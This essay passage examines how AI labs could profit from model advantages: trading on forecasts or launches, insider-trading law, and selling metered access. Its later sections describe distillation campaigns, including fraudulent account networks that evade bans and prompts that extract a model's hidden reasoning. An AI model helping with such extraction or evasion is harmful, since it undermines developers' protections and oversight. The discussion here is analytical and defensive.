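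Language models allow a more direct test. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether news headlines were good or bad for the companies they mentioned. The headlines covered 4,123 US stocks from October 2021 to May 2024, and all appeared after the model's training data ended. Buying shares with good overnight news and betting against those with bad news returned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. Those costs would have wiped out the gain for most investors, though perhaps not for market makers, who trade very cheaply.

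The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang say the decline fits a theory in which prices become more accurate as investors adopt language models, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

The timing weakens this evidence further. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. More than half of the decline, from 6.54 to 3.68, had already happened by then, so traders using ChatGPT can't have caused that part. They may well have contributed to the later decline. The 6.54 figure also covers only three months, so a short run of good luck could have inflated it.

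The study weakens one of Abramovitch's examples, because prices adjusted quickly after earnings reports and left GPT-4 little to predict. There was more to earn after news that was harder to interpret, such as reports of insiders trading their company's shares, and GPT-4 also did much better than smaller models on such news. If a lab's unreleased model has an edge in reading public news, that edge is more likely to be in hard-to-interpret news than in earnings reports.

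### How much there is to win

Abramovitch estimates that the industry's net trading revenue is $200 billion a year and that some of the most successful firms make as much as $50 billion. Even if both figures are right, a large lab would struggle to replace its sales with trading. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year at its rate for the third quarter of 2026. To earn that much from trading, it would have to take about a third of the industry's revenue and overtake every existing firm. It would save the cost of serving its customers, but most of its computing bill is for research and development. A lab that held back only its newest model would lose less in fees, so it could make do with a smaller trading profit.

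Much of the $200 billion isn't a reward for secret forecasts, because trading firms also make money as market makers, buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one. A lab with an excellent forecasting model would have to build a different business to earn that part.

In *The Value of Information*, Kadan and Manela (2026) estimated how much traders can earn from private information about US shares. In Kyle's model and others based on it, informed traders gain what noise traders lose. Outsiders can't tell which orders are noise, but informed traders spread their orders out smoothly to hide them, so almost all of the minute-by-minute connection between orders and prices comes from noise traders. Kadan and Manela therefore multiplied each minute's price change by that minute's net buying and added up the results for 8,300 stocks between 2003 and 2024.

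By this measure, all the informed traders in an average stock could together gain about $13,700 a day, or $3.5 million a year. The data cover roughly 2,700 stocks on a typical day, so the total comes to about $9 billion a year, or 0.04% of the market's value. That would have covered about seven weeks of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026. The value of information more than triples on days when companies announce earnings, but these are only about 1% of trading days. A firm that traded only on those days could earn at most 0.0014% of the market's value, or around $0.3 billion a year.

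The $9 billion leaves out options, bonds, currencies, commodities and foreign shares. It also reflects what traders knew between 2003 and 2024, and a much better forecaster could earn more. In Kyle's model, a firm that could foresee price movements twice as large would make twice the profit, but that profit would come from noise traders, and some might stop trading as their losses grew.

Kadan and Manela were more surprised by what investors pay for forecasts. Investors spent about 0.50% of the market's value each year trying to beat the market, mostly on fund managers' fees. That is more than ten times what the information appears to be worth. In 2024, they spent $135 billion. If the estimates are right, a lab might earn more by managing other people's money than by trading on its own forecasts, though it would have to persuade investors that its forecasts were good.

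The best-known firm that keeps a trading method secret is Renaissance Technologies, the investment company that runs the Medallion fund. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the company, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and made more than $100 billion in trading gains. Renaissance closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the remaining outsiders' money, so it now serves mainly the company's own staff. Renaissance has also paid out profits regularly to keep the fund from growing too large, because larger trades would move prices against it.

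Medallion is evidence that a firm can protect a trading edge for decades, and Kyle's model would predict its limited size. But it is the most successful of a very large number of funds, many of which had secrets that turned out to be worthless. Its gains over 31 years average a little over $3 billion a year, about a twentieth of Anthropic's spending commitments for the twelve months after September 2026.

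### Contests between AI models

Several organisations have let AI models trade against each other with real money. In the autumn of 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 each lost more than 40% of their money, with GPT-5 last at $4,126. The six models started with $60,000 in total and ended with about $42,300.

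Nof1's next round used US shares. It gave eight models $10,000 each and ran from November 20 to December 3, 2025, according to a student research project, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. Grok 4.20, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, won. Gairola (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* that the model had competed as an unnamed "mystery model".

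In a third contest, ten models traded currencies for six weeks. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* reports that Qwen, Kimi and Seed made the most money, GPT roughly broke even, and Claude and DeepSeek lost substantial amounts.

The rankings change a lot from one test to the next. DeepSeek made money in cryptocurrencies but lost it in currencies. Kimi did well in currencies but lost 24.2% in a simulation of the Chinese stock market. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes this simulation, which a team at Tsinghua University ran on data from January 2024 to April 2026. The team disguised the companies so that the models couldn't rely on remembering which shares had gone up. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% while the market index gained 36.9%. Qwen models did well in all three markets, but these were different versions, and with so many models competing, one family could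 have done this by luck.

Luck is hard to rule out in such short contests. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 is good, but it takes about four years of results to distinguish it from chance by the usual statistical standard. Over two weeks, its expected gain is a fifth of the typical random movement in its returns.

Most of the competitors were also models that anyone could use. If one of them had found a reliable way to profit from public news, thousands of traders could have asked it for the same advice and would then have raced each other to trade on it, as Holden and Subrahmanyam describe. Poor results from public models are therefore weak evidence of what a lab could earn with a model that nobody else had. Grok 4.20's win is the closest thing to a test of that, but it is based on only two weeks of trading with $10,000.

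## Taking market positions before announcing an advance

Inventors can buy or sell the assets their invention will affect, then choose when to move prices by announcing it, whereas a trader with a private forecast has to wait for events to prove it right.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, made this point with Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Whitney patented the gin in 1794 and spent years pursuing people who copied it, with little success. But the gin was likely to change the price of cotton, of land that could grow it, of the enslaved people whom planters forced to work that land, and of businesses that stored and shipped the crop. Because Whitney knew about the gin before anyone else, he could have bought cotton land and then shown everyone how to build the machine. The copying that made his patent almost worthless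 would then have made him richer, because each new gin increased the demand for land.

### Where the profit comes from

Hirshleifer distinguished an invention's technological effects from its pecuniary effects. The technological effects are improvements in what people can produce, such as more clean cotton from a day's work. The pecuniary effects are transfers of wealth caused by price changes. If Whitney had bought a field the day before announcing the cotton gin, he would have gained what the seller lost.

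A numerical example in the paper shows how large the pecuniary gain can be. Everyone in an imaginary community has 100 units of corn now and will receive 200 next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. They can trade promises of future corn: one unit to be delivered if the weather is good costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and one unit to be delivered if it is bad costs 0.5. Each person's wealth, measured in today's corn, is therefore 100 + (200 × 0.3) + (80 × 0.5) = 200 units.

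One person learns that the weather will be good and spends all 200 units on good-weather promises, getting 667 of them. When the news comes out, the price of these promises rises to 0.5 and the person's wealth rises to 333 units. There is no more corn than before, so the gain comes from the people who sold the promises. The informed person also has good reason to spread the news, because the promises have to rise in price before they can pay for anything else.

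News about the weather can benefit everyone if people can act on it. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn to plant either a crop that yields 25 units in good weather or one that yields 24 in bad weather. At the prices before the news is public, the good-weather crop is worth 7.5 units and the bad-weather crop 12. Even someone who knows the weather will be good therefore plants the bad-weather crop and sells the promise of its harvest for 12 before the news is out. People plant the good-weather crop only once the news is public.

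An inventor who trades first thus has a reason to publish, and society benefits from the publication. But the trading profit can also attract too much research. Hirshleifer argued that an inventor whose patent already captured the full technological benefit would be overpaid if speculation added to it. *Speculative Profits, Innovation, And Growth* supports this with a model of a growing economy, in which speculative profits on top of patent profits can lead companies to spend too much on research. Hirshleifer also suggested that such overspending could happen in a perfectly competitive economy without patents, but the paper casts doubt on this. A lab that sold access to its models and also traded on its announcements would be closer to the patent holder.

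### Why Whitney might still have failed

The inventor's capital limits the profit. If Whitney had put $5,000 into cotton land and its price had doubled, he would have made $5,000, however many millions the gin was worth to the country. He could have looked for partners, but he would have had to convince them without giving the secret away.

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to an invention. Whitney's cotton gin made cotton cheaper to process, but a war or a bad harvest could still have raised the price of cotton. Hirshleifer called such risks "uninsurable" because Whitney had no market in which to bet on the gin's effect alone.

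The price changes that an invention causes may have little to do with its worth. Hirshleifer's example is a minor change in locomotive design that leads planners to choose a different route for a railway, so that land prices soar in one valley and collapse in another. A major advance in pure mathematics might not move any price at all. Hirshleifer therefore couldn't say whether speculation would pay inventors too much or too little, and didn't conclude that society could do without patents.

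### AI launches that moved share prices

On Friday, January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapted Claude Cowork, its workplace assistant, to fields such as law and finance. The following Tuesday, shares in companies that sell legal and financial information fell sharply. The figures below come from The Star's *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026), InvestmentNews' *AI fears slam software stocks as Anthropic, Apple sharpen competition* (2026) and The Edge Singapore.

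| Company or index | Fall on February 3, 2026 |
|---|---|
| LegalZoom | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | more than 15% |
| RELX | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | about 13% |
| FactSet | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | 9% |
| A fund that tracks US software shares | 4.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.4% |
| S&P 500 | 0.8% |

The plugins probably caused much of this, since the companies that fell furthest sold the kind of work the plugins could do. But software shares were already falling. The software fund had lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, and Tuesday was its sixth losing day in a row. Thomson Reuters had lost nearly half its value in a year, and earlier that week an analyst had cut the target price for its shares from C$300 to C$190, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*.

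A lab could have profited by shorting these shares, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other lab did this. It would have taken a lot of capital. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were about $1.35 billion a week. To cover one week's expenses from a 15% fall, it would have needed to short $9 billion of shares without pushing their prices down in the process. Most launches have smaller effects. *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Microsoft's shares fell by about 2% in November after Anthropic released tools for spreadsheets, whiteboards and data dashboards. With a 2% fall, covering the same week's expenses would have required a position of about $67 billion.

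The February falls would also have been hard to foresee. Anyone could read about the plugins on Friday and sell on Monday, but the biggest falls came on Tuesday. Knowing about the launch early was therefore worth little without a good guess about how other investors would react. Their reaction may also have been wrong. By February 24, Anthropic was announcing that Cowork would work with LegalZoom's software, and the chief executive of Thomson Reuters was appearing at its event, according to the Law Gazette. A lab that had shorted these companies would have been betting against its own business partners.

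A week after the sell-off, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine offered a "business plan for Sam Altman" in *The AI Whateverpocalypse Trade* (Levine 2026). Altman would build an AI application for some line of business, release it on a Tuesday morning and describe it in bland, optimistic terms. He would then go on financial television and smirk ruefully when asked whether the product would put financial advisers out of business. If he had sold the advisers' shares short on Monday, this would be Hirshleifer's scheme, except that he would profit by alarming investors, whether or not the product worked.

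A lab can also profit from publicity by selling its own shares, without taking a secret position. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares in November 2026, so an impressive launch that raised the price by $1 would have brought in about $801 million more. To earn as much from a 15% fall in other companies' shares, it would have had to short more than $5 billion of them.

### What US law allows

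The US ban on insider trading rests largely on Rule 10b-5, a general rule against securities fraud that doesn't mention insider trading. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* describes how regulators and courts built the ban from this rule. In 1961 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided that insiders who know something important about their company must either disclose it or not trade. A federal appeals court adopted this requirement in 1968, in a case about the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur.

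That case resembles the story of Whitney's gin. Texas Gulf found rich ore in Ontario in 1963 and kept quiet about it while it bought the surrounding land. The court accepted that the company had a good business reason for secrecy, but held that insiders who bought its shares before the announcement had broken the law. The court said that anyone with important inside information had to disclose it to investors or abstain from trading.

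The Supreme Court later narrowed the rule to people who owe a duty to those they trade with, as a company's insiders do to its shareholders. In *Chiarella* (1980), it held that traders have no general duty to share information with each other, and it repeated this in *Dirks* (1983). In *O'Hagan* (1997), it extended the ban to people who misappropriate information. O'Hagan, a partner in a law firm, bought shares in a company knowing that one of the firm's clients planned a takeover bid for it. He owed no duty to the sellers, but he had deceived the source of his information.

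Under this rule, an Anthropic employee who knew about the legal plugins and sold Thomson Reuters short would be in serious trouble, because the information belonged to Anthropic. Anthropic itself wouldn't break the rule by making the same trade, because a company can't misappropriate its own plans. Companies preparing a takeover rely on this when they buy shares in the target before announcing a bid, although they have to disclose their stake once it passes 5%. A company can't do the same with its own shares, because if it buys them back while hiding good news, it is trading against shareholders to whom it owes a duty.

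Courts have also considered shadow trading, in which insiders use confidential information to trade in related companies. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes, he bought options on Incyte, a similar company whose shares were likely to rise on the news, and made about $107,000. The SEC sued, and in 2024 a jury found him liable. Medivation's policy had barred staff from using its confidential information to trade in other listed companies. An employee of a lab with a similar policy couldn't avoid liability by trading in a competitor or a supplier instead.

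US law therefore seems to leave a lab itself fairly free to trade in other companies' shares before a launch. But trading on what a customer had told the lab in confidence about its business would be misappropriation, and exaggerating what the lab's product could do in order to move prices would be fraud. The rules are stricter in Britain and the European Union, where RELX and Wolters Kluwer are based. The ban there covers anyone who has inside information and knows, or should know, that it is inside information, whatever duties they owe.

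### Manne's case for letting insiders trade

The law professor Henry Manne argued in 1966, in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*, that companies should be able to let insiders trade. A salary suits work that an employer can describe in advance, but nobody can write a contract that specifies an unforeseen discovery and its price. If innovators could buy shares before their discovery was announced, they would profit when the price rose, and would earn more from news that investors valued more. Their buying would also move the price towards its proper level earlier.

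The main difficulty is that people can profit from the trade by knowing a secret, whether or not they helped create it. If an engineer with $50,000 to invest makes a discovery that will raise the share price by 10%, the engineer can make $5,000. A director who did none of the work but has $5 million to invest can make $500,000. Both could also profit from a failure by selling the shares short before the company admitted it.

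Insiders would also gain from controlling when the news came out. If the engineer could save another $5,000 a month to invest, delaying the announcement by a year would raise the profit from $5,000 to $11,000. During that year, nobody outside the company could use the discovery. Manne's defenders can answer that the delay wouldn't last. Once insiders have bought their shares they want publicity, as Hirshleifer's speculator does, and if several know the secret, each has to buy quickly before the others' trades move the price. That answer is reasonable when many people know the secret, but less convincing for a small team that controls both the research and the date of the announcement.

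### Bets on model releases

Employees can now bet directly on their employers' announcements through prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, which take bets on questions like whether a lab will release a model by a certain date. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025).

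This doesn't prove that the bettors were insiders, since some people will always guess a date correctly. The same goes for a larger set of bets that the data company Unusual Whales flagged as suspicious. Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets* reports 77 such positions in 60 accounts since 2023, including 13 new accounts that staked $309,486 before OpenAI launched its web browser.

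OpenAI has fired at least one employee after concluding that they had used confidential information in prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reported the firing in February 2026, quoting Wired. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the bets. Its policy forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, and other companies have been extending their share-trading policies to cover these markets.

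In a related case, prosecutors say a Google security engineer made more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for on Google, as ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reported in May. The bets concerned search data, not model releases, but the case may decide how far misappropriation law reaches into prediction markets. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* called the allegations novel. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

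The sums are tiny next to a lab's revenue, but a lab still has reason to care, because an insider's bet on a release date shifts odds that competitors can see. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted people with inside information because their bets make the odds more accurate. Kalshi now polices insiders heavily, opening more than 200 investigations in 2025 and even more in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Survival is at stake* (2026).

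### Trading on a thesis that everyone can read

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did roughly the reverse of what Hirshleifer recommended to Whitney. In 2024 he published an essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AI would advance very quickly. He then started a hedge fund with the same name, based largely on the essay. The fund held more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old’s $1.5 billion hedge fund*.

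If share prices had already reflected the essay, the fund could have expected only a normal return for the risks it took. Instead, it reported a gain of 439% for the first half of 2026. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* describes the thesis as a bet that better AI would require enormous spending on chips, memory, data centres and power, and this spending did happen. Trading on a public argument can be profitable if most investors read it, don't believe it, and later change their minds.

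The fund then lost about 67% in July. It had borrowed heavily to buy AI shares. When they fell, its banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. Its assets dropped from $45 billion at the start of the month to about $10 billion, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. Some banks had offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital. A fund that borrowed four times its capital would own $5 of shares for every $1 of its own money, so a 20% fall would erase its capital. Some of the shares recovered soon after the sale.

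Even so, Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reported that the fund was up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, despite losing 65% in the third quarter. That figure doesn't include the fall in AI shares in October. Investors' results also depended heavily on when they invested. By the end of September, $100 invested in January would have grown to about $189, while $100 invested at the start of July would have shrunk to $35.

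It is hard to say how much of this was due to the thesis. Borrowing magnified the fund's gains and losses, and people are writing about it partly because its early results were extraordinary. The fund also owned a stake in Anthropic, worth about $5 billion in July, that most readers of the essay couldn't buy. Its bet against software companies such as Adobe failed, although the February sell-off had seemed to support it.

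Publishing the essay solved one of Whitney's problems by helping Aschenbrenner, who had no investing experience, raise other people's money. But being well known also had drawbacks. Aschenbrenner partly blamed the July losses on short sellers who had targeted the shares he owned, so he may have needed secrecy for his positions more than for his ideas. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. In the letter, which runs to more than 160 pages, Aschenbrenner predicts that most of today's companies will lose their value. He wrote it for his investors, but a stock analyst posted it online.

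### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so investors can now bet on its news directly. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on November 25 while shares in AI infrastructure companies fell. Insider trading law already covered Anthropic's shares before the listing, but employees could now trade them within seconds of hearing inside news. Directors and senior executives must report their trades, usually within two business days, and hand over any profit from buying and selling shares within a six-month period.

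The company must publish regular audited accounts and promptly report certain events, such as a major acquisition or a serious cyberattack. It also can't give selected investors important news before everyone else. To show a fund manager a new model in private, it would need the manager to agree to keep quiet about it, and the manager then couldn't trade on what they had seen.

However, a listed company doesn't have to announce everything important it knows. Anthropic can train a much better model and say nothing for months, as long as no specific rule requires disclosure, its earlier statements don't become misleading and it doesn't trade in its own shares in the meantime. The listing therefore doesn't stop it from taking a position in other companies' shares before a launch, but would make a large position harder to conceal, because the gains or losses would appear in the accounts and shareholders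 might ask why a software company was betting against its customers.

Those disclosures would mostly come too late to spoil the trade, because the secret has to last only until the lab has taken its position. Texas Gulf needed about five months from finding the ore to announcing it, because it had to buy land from one owner after another. A lab that traded in large listed companies could finish in days or weeks, and would then want as much publicity as possible. It could still keep its weights and methods secret, since investors only need to believe that the product works.

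## Selling the use of a model while keeping the model

A lab that sells access to a model has to protect that model for as long as it sells access, whereas a lab that trades before an announcement has to keep its secret for only a few days. Economists have long doubted that anyone can sell knowledge without losing control of it.

### Arrow's problem and metered access

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave two reasons for this doubt. One is the problem, mentioned earlier, that buyers can't judge information until they have it. The other is that a buyer can copy the information at almost no cost and resell it, which ends the original seller's monopoly. Without legal protection, an owner could keep the monopoly only by being the sole user, and might use the information less well than others would.

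Arrow noted that the first problem disappears if the seller can keep control over how buyers use the information. Patents are meant to give sellers that control by law, while labs get it technically through metered access. The model stays on computers that the lab controls or rents, and customers send questions and pay for the answers by the token. They never receive the weights or learn the methods. Someone who pays to have Claude review a contract has to pay again to have it review another.

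Customers still can't judge an answer before they pay for it. But each answer costs little, and after the model has reviewed a hundred contracts for them, they know roughly what the next review will be worth. Arrow expected buyers of information to rely on the average value of past purchases in this way.

### What a lab loses by selling

The third premise of the argument for secrecy was that selling spreads the advantage. A small example shows how much this costs the lab. Suppose a model makes a new product possible, such as instant contract reviews, and running the model costs nothing. Buyers will take a quantity q at a price of

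p = 1 − q

If only one firm can use the model, it sells 0.5 units at a price of 0.5 and earns 0.25, the most anyone can earn in this market. If ten firms can use it for free and each decides how much to sell, the price falls to about 0.09 and they earn about 0.08 between them, so sharing the model cuts total profit by about two-thirds.

Now suppose the lab charges the firms a fee, f, for each unit they produce. If there are N firms, the lab collects

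f(1 − f) · N/(N + 1)

which is largest when the fee is 0.5. With ten firms, this comes to about 0.23. The fee raises the firms' costs, so they produce 0.45 units between them instead of 0.91, and the price stays high. The lab can even collect the full 0.25 by lowering the fee slightly and adding a small subscription.

| Who uses the model | Price of the product | Lab's income | Other firms' profit |
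|---|---|---|---|
| The lab alone | 0.50 | 0.25 | none |
| Ten firms, for free | 0.09 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Ten firms, for a fee of 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Ten firms, for a fee of 0.45 and a subscription of 0.0025 each | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

If a model has no close substitute, a lab can sell access to it and keep almost all of the rent. Buyers of the final product gain nothing from the wider access, because they pay the same price as if the lab had kept the model to itself.

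A lab that charges the simple fee earns about 9% less than it would as the model's only user. If the lab would be 10% worse than its customers at running their business, it earns more by selling access. Those customers include hospitals, law firms and software companies, so Arrow's point that owners can be bad at using their own information is a strong reason to sell.

### When charging by use fails

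The fee protects the lab's rent only if customers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. If anyone can run an equally good open-weight model for 0.1 per unit, the lab can't charge more than that, so its income falls to about 0.08. Keeping the model in-house would do little good, because the lab would then compete with ten firms using the open-weight model and earn even less, about 0.03.

Another problem is that customers can resell or share what they buy. If many people need the same answer, one of them can buy it and pass it on. Customers can also share access, particularly if they pay a flat subscription fee rather than a fee for each question. US security agencies say that Chinese AI companies have saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

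Charging by use also works badly for trading. The ten firms in the example reduce each other's profits too, but they pay the fee on every unit they sell, which limits the damage. A trader pays once for a forecast, whether they then buy a hundred shares or a million. To limit the trading, the lab would have to charge for each share bought, and it can't see its customers' trades. Arrow made a similar point about production, where a firm can apply the same information to any amount of output.

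### How competitors copy a model through its answers

When a lab sells access to a model, competitors can copy some of its capabilities, mainly through distillation. A competitor sends many prompts to the stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two further techniques. Copiers had Claude write practice tasks for their models, and had it grade answers so that their models could learn by trial and error. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result of this copying depends partly on how many answers the copier can get and how much computing power it has for training.

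US labs complained about this repeatedly in 2026. The figures below come from The Decoder, Anthropic's February statement, an Anthropic letter seen by Reuters, and Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

| Complaint | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Companies and researchers | More than 100,000 requests in one campaign |
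| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million exchanges |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts in two days and 15,000 suspicious users in all |

These are the companies' own accusations, and the evidence behind them varies. Anthropic says it matched data from the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot.

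Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs got around this by using services that resell access through large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. The Alibaba campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks, averaging roughly 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily match that, so the volume from any one account would not have looked suspicious.

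Copying a model also costs much less than developing one. Even if each exchange had cost a dollar, Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $29 million, less than Anthropic spent on computing power on an average day in the first half of 2026. The copier also has to pay to train its own model, but it avoids much of the research.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy. They accused six companies of using it to develop models faster and more cheaply. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

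Part of the agencies' account can't be right, because they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release these until August and September 2025. It is also hard to tell how much the copying contributed. SCSP, an American think tank, acknowledges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, and that test scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

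Labs can ban accounts and check customers' identities more carefully, but it is hard to stop copiers from buying conversations that other people have had with a model, as Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. US export controls also don't cover distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported when Anthropic asked the government for help against Alibaba.

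The agencies suggest that labs subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers to make those answers less useful for training. This would add noise without making the product worse for everyone, but a wrongly suspected customer would unknowingly be paying for worse answers.

### Hiding the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. This text is especially useful to anyone trying to copy the model because it shows the steps the model took to solve the problem. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one motive. Hiding the full text has since become common among frontier labs.

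O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI tested how well summaries protect a model's reasoning by training smaller models on coding and security tasks. The models given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries. Summaries don't protect the reasoning completely, because a copier can train another model to guess the missing steps.

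The 16,000 prompts in OpenAI's September complaint were attempts to obtain this hidden text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that extracted reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. OpenAI has since made extraction much harder. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, one kind of attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

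By November 2026, OpenAI was emphasising safety, arguing in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that a model's exact reasoning needs protection because a copier could use it to build a model with dangerous hacking skills. The concern is reasonable, but a company that cared only about profit would hide the same text, so hiding it doesn't reveal which motive matters more.

Secrecy may also help a lab in court. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a model's ordinary answers are hard to protect as trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them. Full reasoning that the lab hides from customers would be easier to protect.

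Hiding a model's reasoning protects the model but makes the product harder for customers to supervise. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

A lab can also limit who buys access. In April 2026, Anthropic offered a preview of a new model, Mythos, only to selected companies, at five times the price of its best public model. Anthropic said it did this because Mythos was very good at finding security weaknesses, which the companies needed time to fix. But *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) also points to commercial benefits. Restricted access makes copying harder and saves scarce computing power. It also weakens companies such as Cursor, which let customers switch easily between labs' models, because those companies can't offer the restricted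 model.

### Complementary assets

A lab may be able to make money even if competitors learn its secrets. In 1986, the economist David Teece asked why inventors so often earn less from an invention than the companies that imitate it. His answer was based on appropriability, which is how well the inventor can control the knowledge behind the invention, and complementary assets, which are the other things a company needs to sell it, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. If knowledge spreads easily, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets.

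Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied this to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They doubted that patents would protect AI models, partly because researchers had already published central ideas such as the transformer, the design behind most language models. They thought secrecy worked better, since people learned much of the skill of training a model on the job. But they expected this protection to weaken as experts became more common and moved between companies, and concluded that secrecy was unlikely to keep competitors out for long.

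They expected a few large companies to dominate anyway. One of their examples is insulin, a market that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than twenty years after important patents expired, because they have the brands and the distribution. Google, Meta and Amazon likewise built their businesses on technology that competitors understood well.

For AI, Azoulay and colleagues name six complementary assets:

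- computing power and the software to use it
- the ability to run a model for large numbers of customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
- training data that isn't public
- data from users, which helps to improve the model

The return on some of these assets, such as computing power, isn't informational rent. But private training data and user data are valuable only while competitors don't have them, so a lab that relies on them still needs secrecy. Azoulay and colleagues' argument therefore implies that less of a lab's profit depends on secrets, but some of it still does.

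Computing power has remained scarce since 2024, as Azoulay and colleagues predicted and Anthropic's third-quarter costs showed. But they also expected newcomers mostly to build applications on the leading companies' models, and Moonshot, founded in 2023, now competes with a model of its own. They had recognized that a company might give its model away to compete, though they were thinking of a giant such as Meta.

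### How long a technical lead lasts

Competitors can respond quickly to a new model. MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers to copy the model when Anthropic released a new version, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half of its traffic to that version. OpenAI announced a hacking-focused model for selected customers a week after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. Neither example shows that the competitor had matched Anthropic's model.

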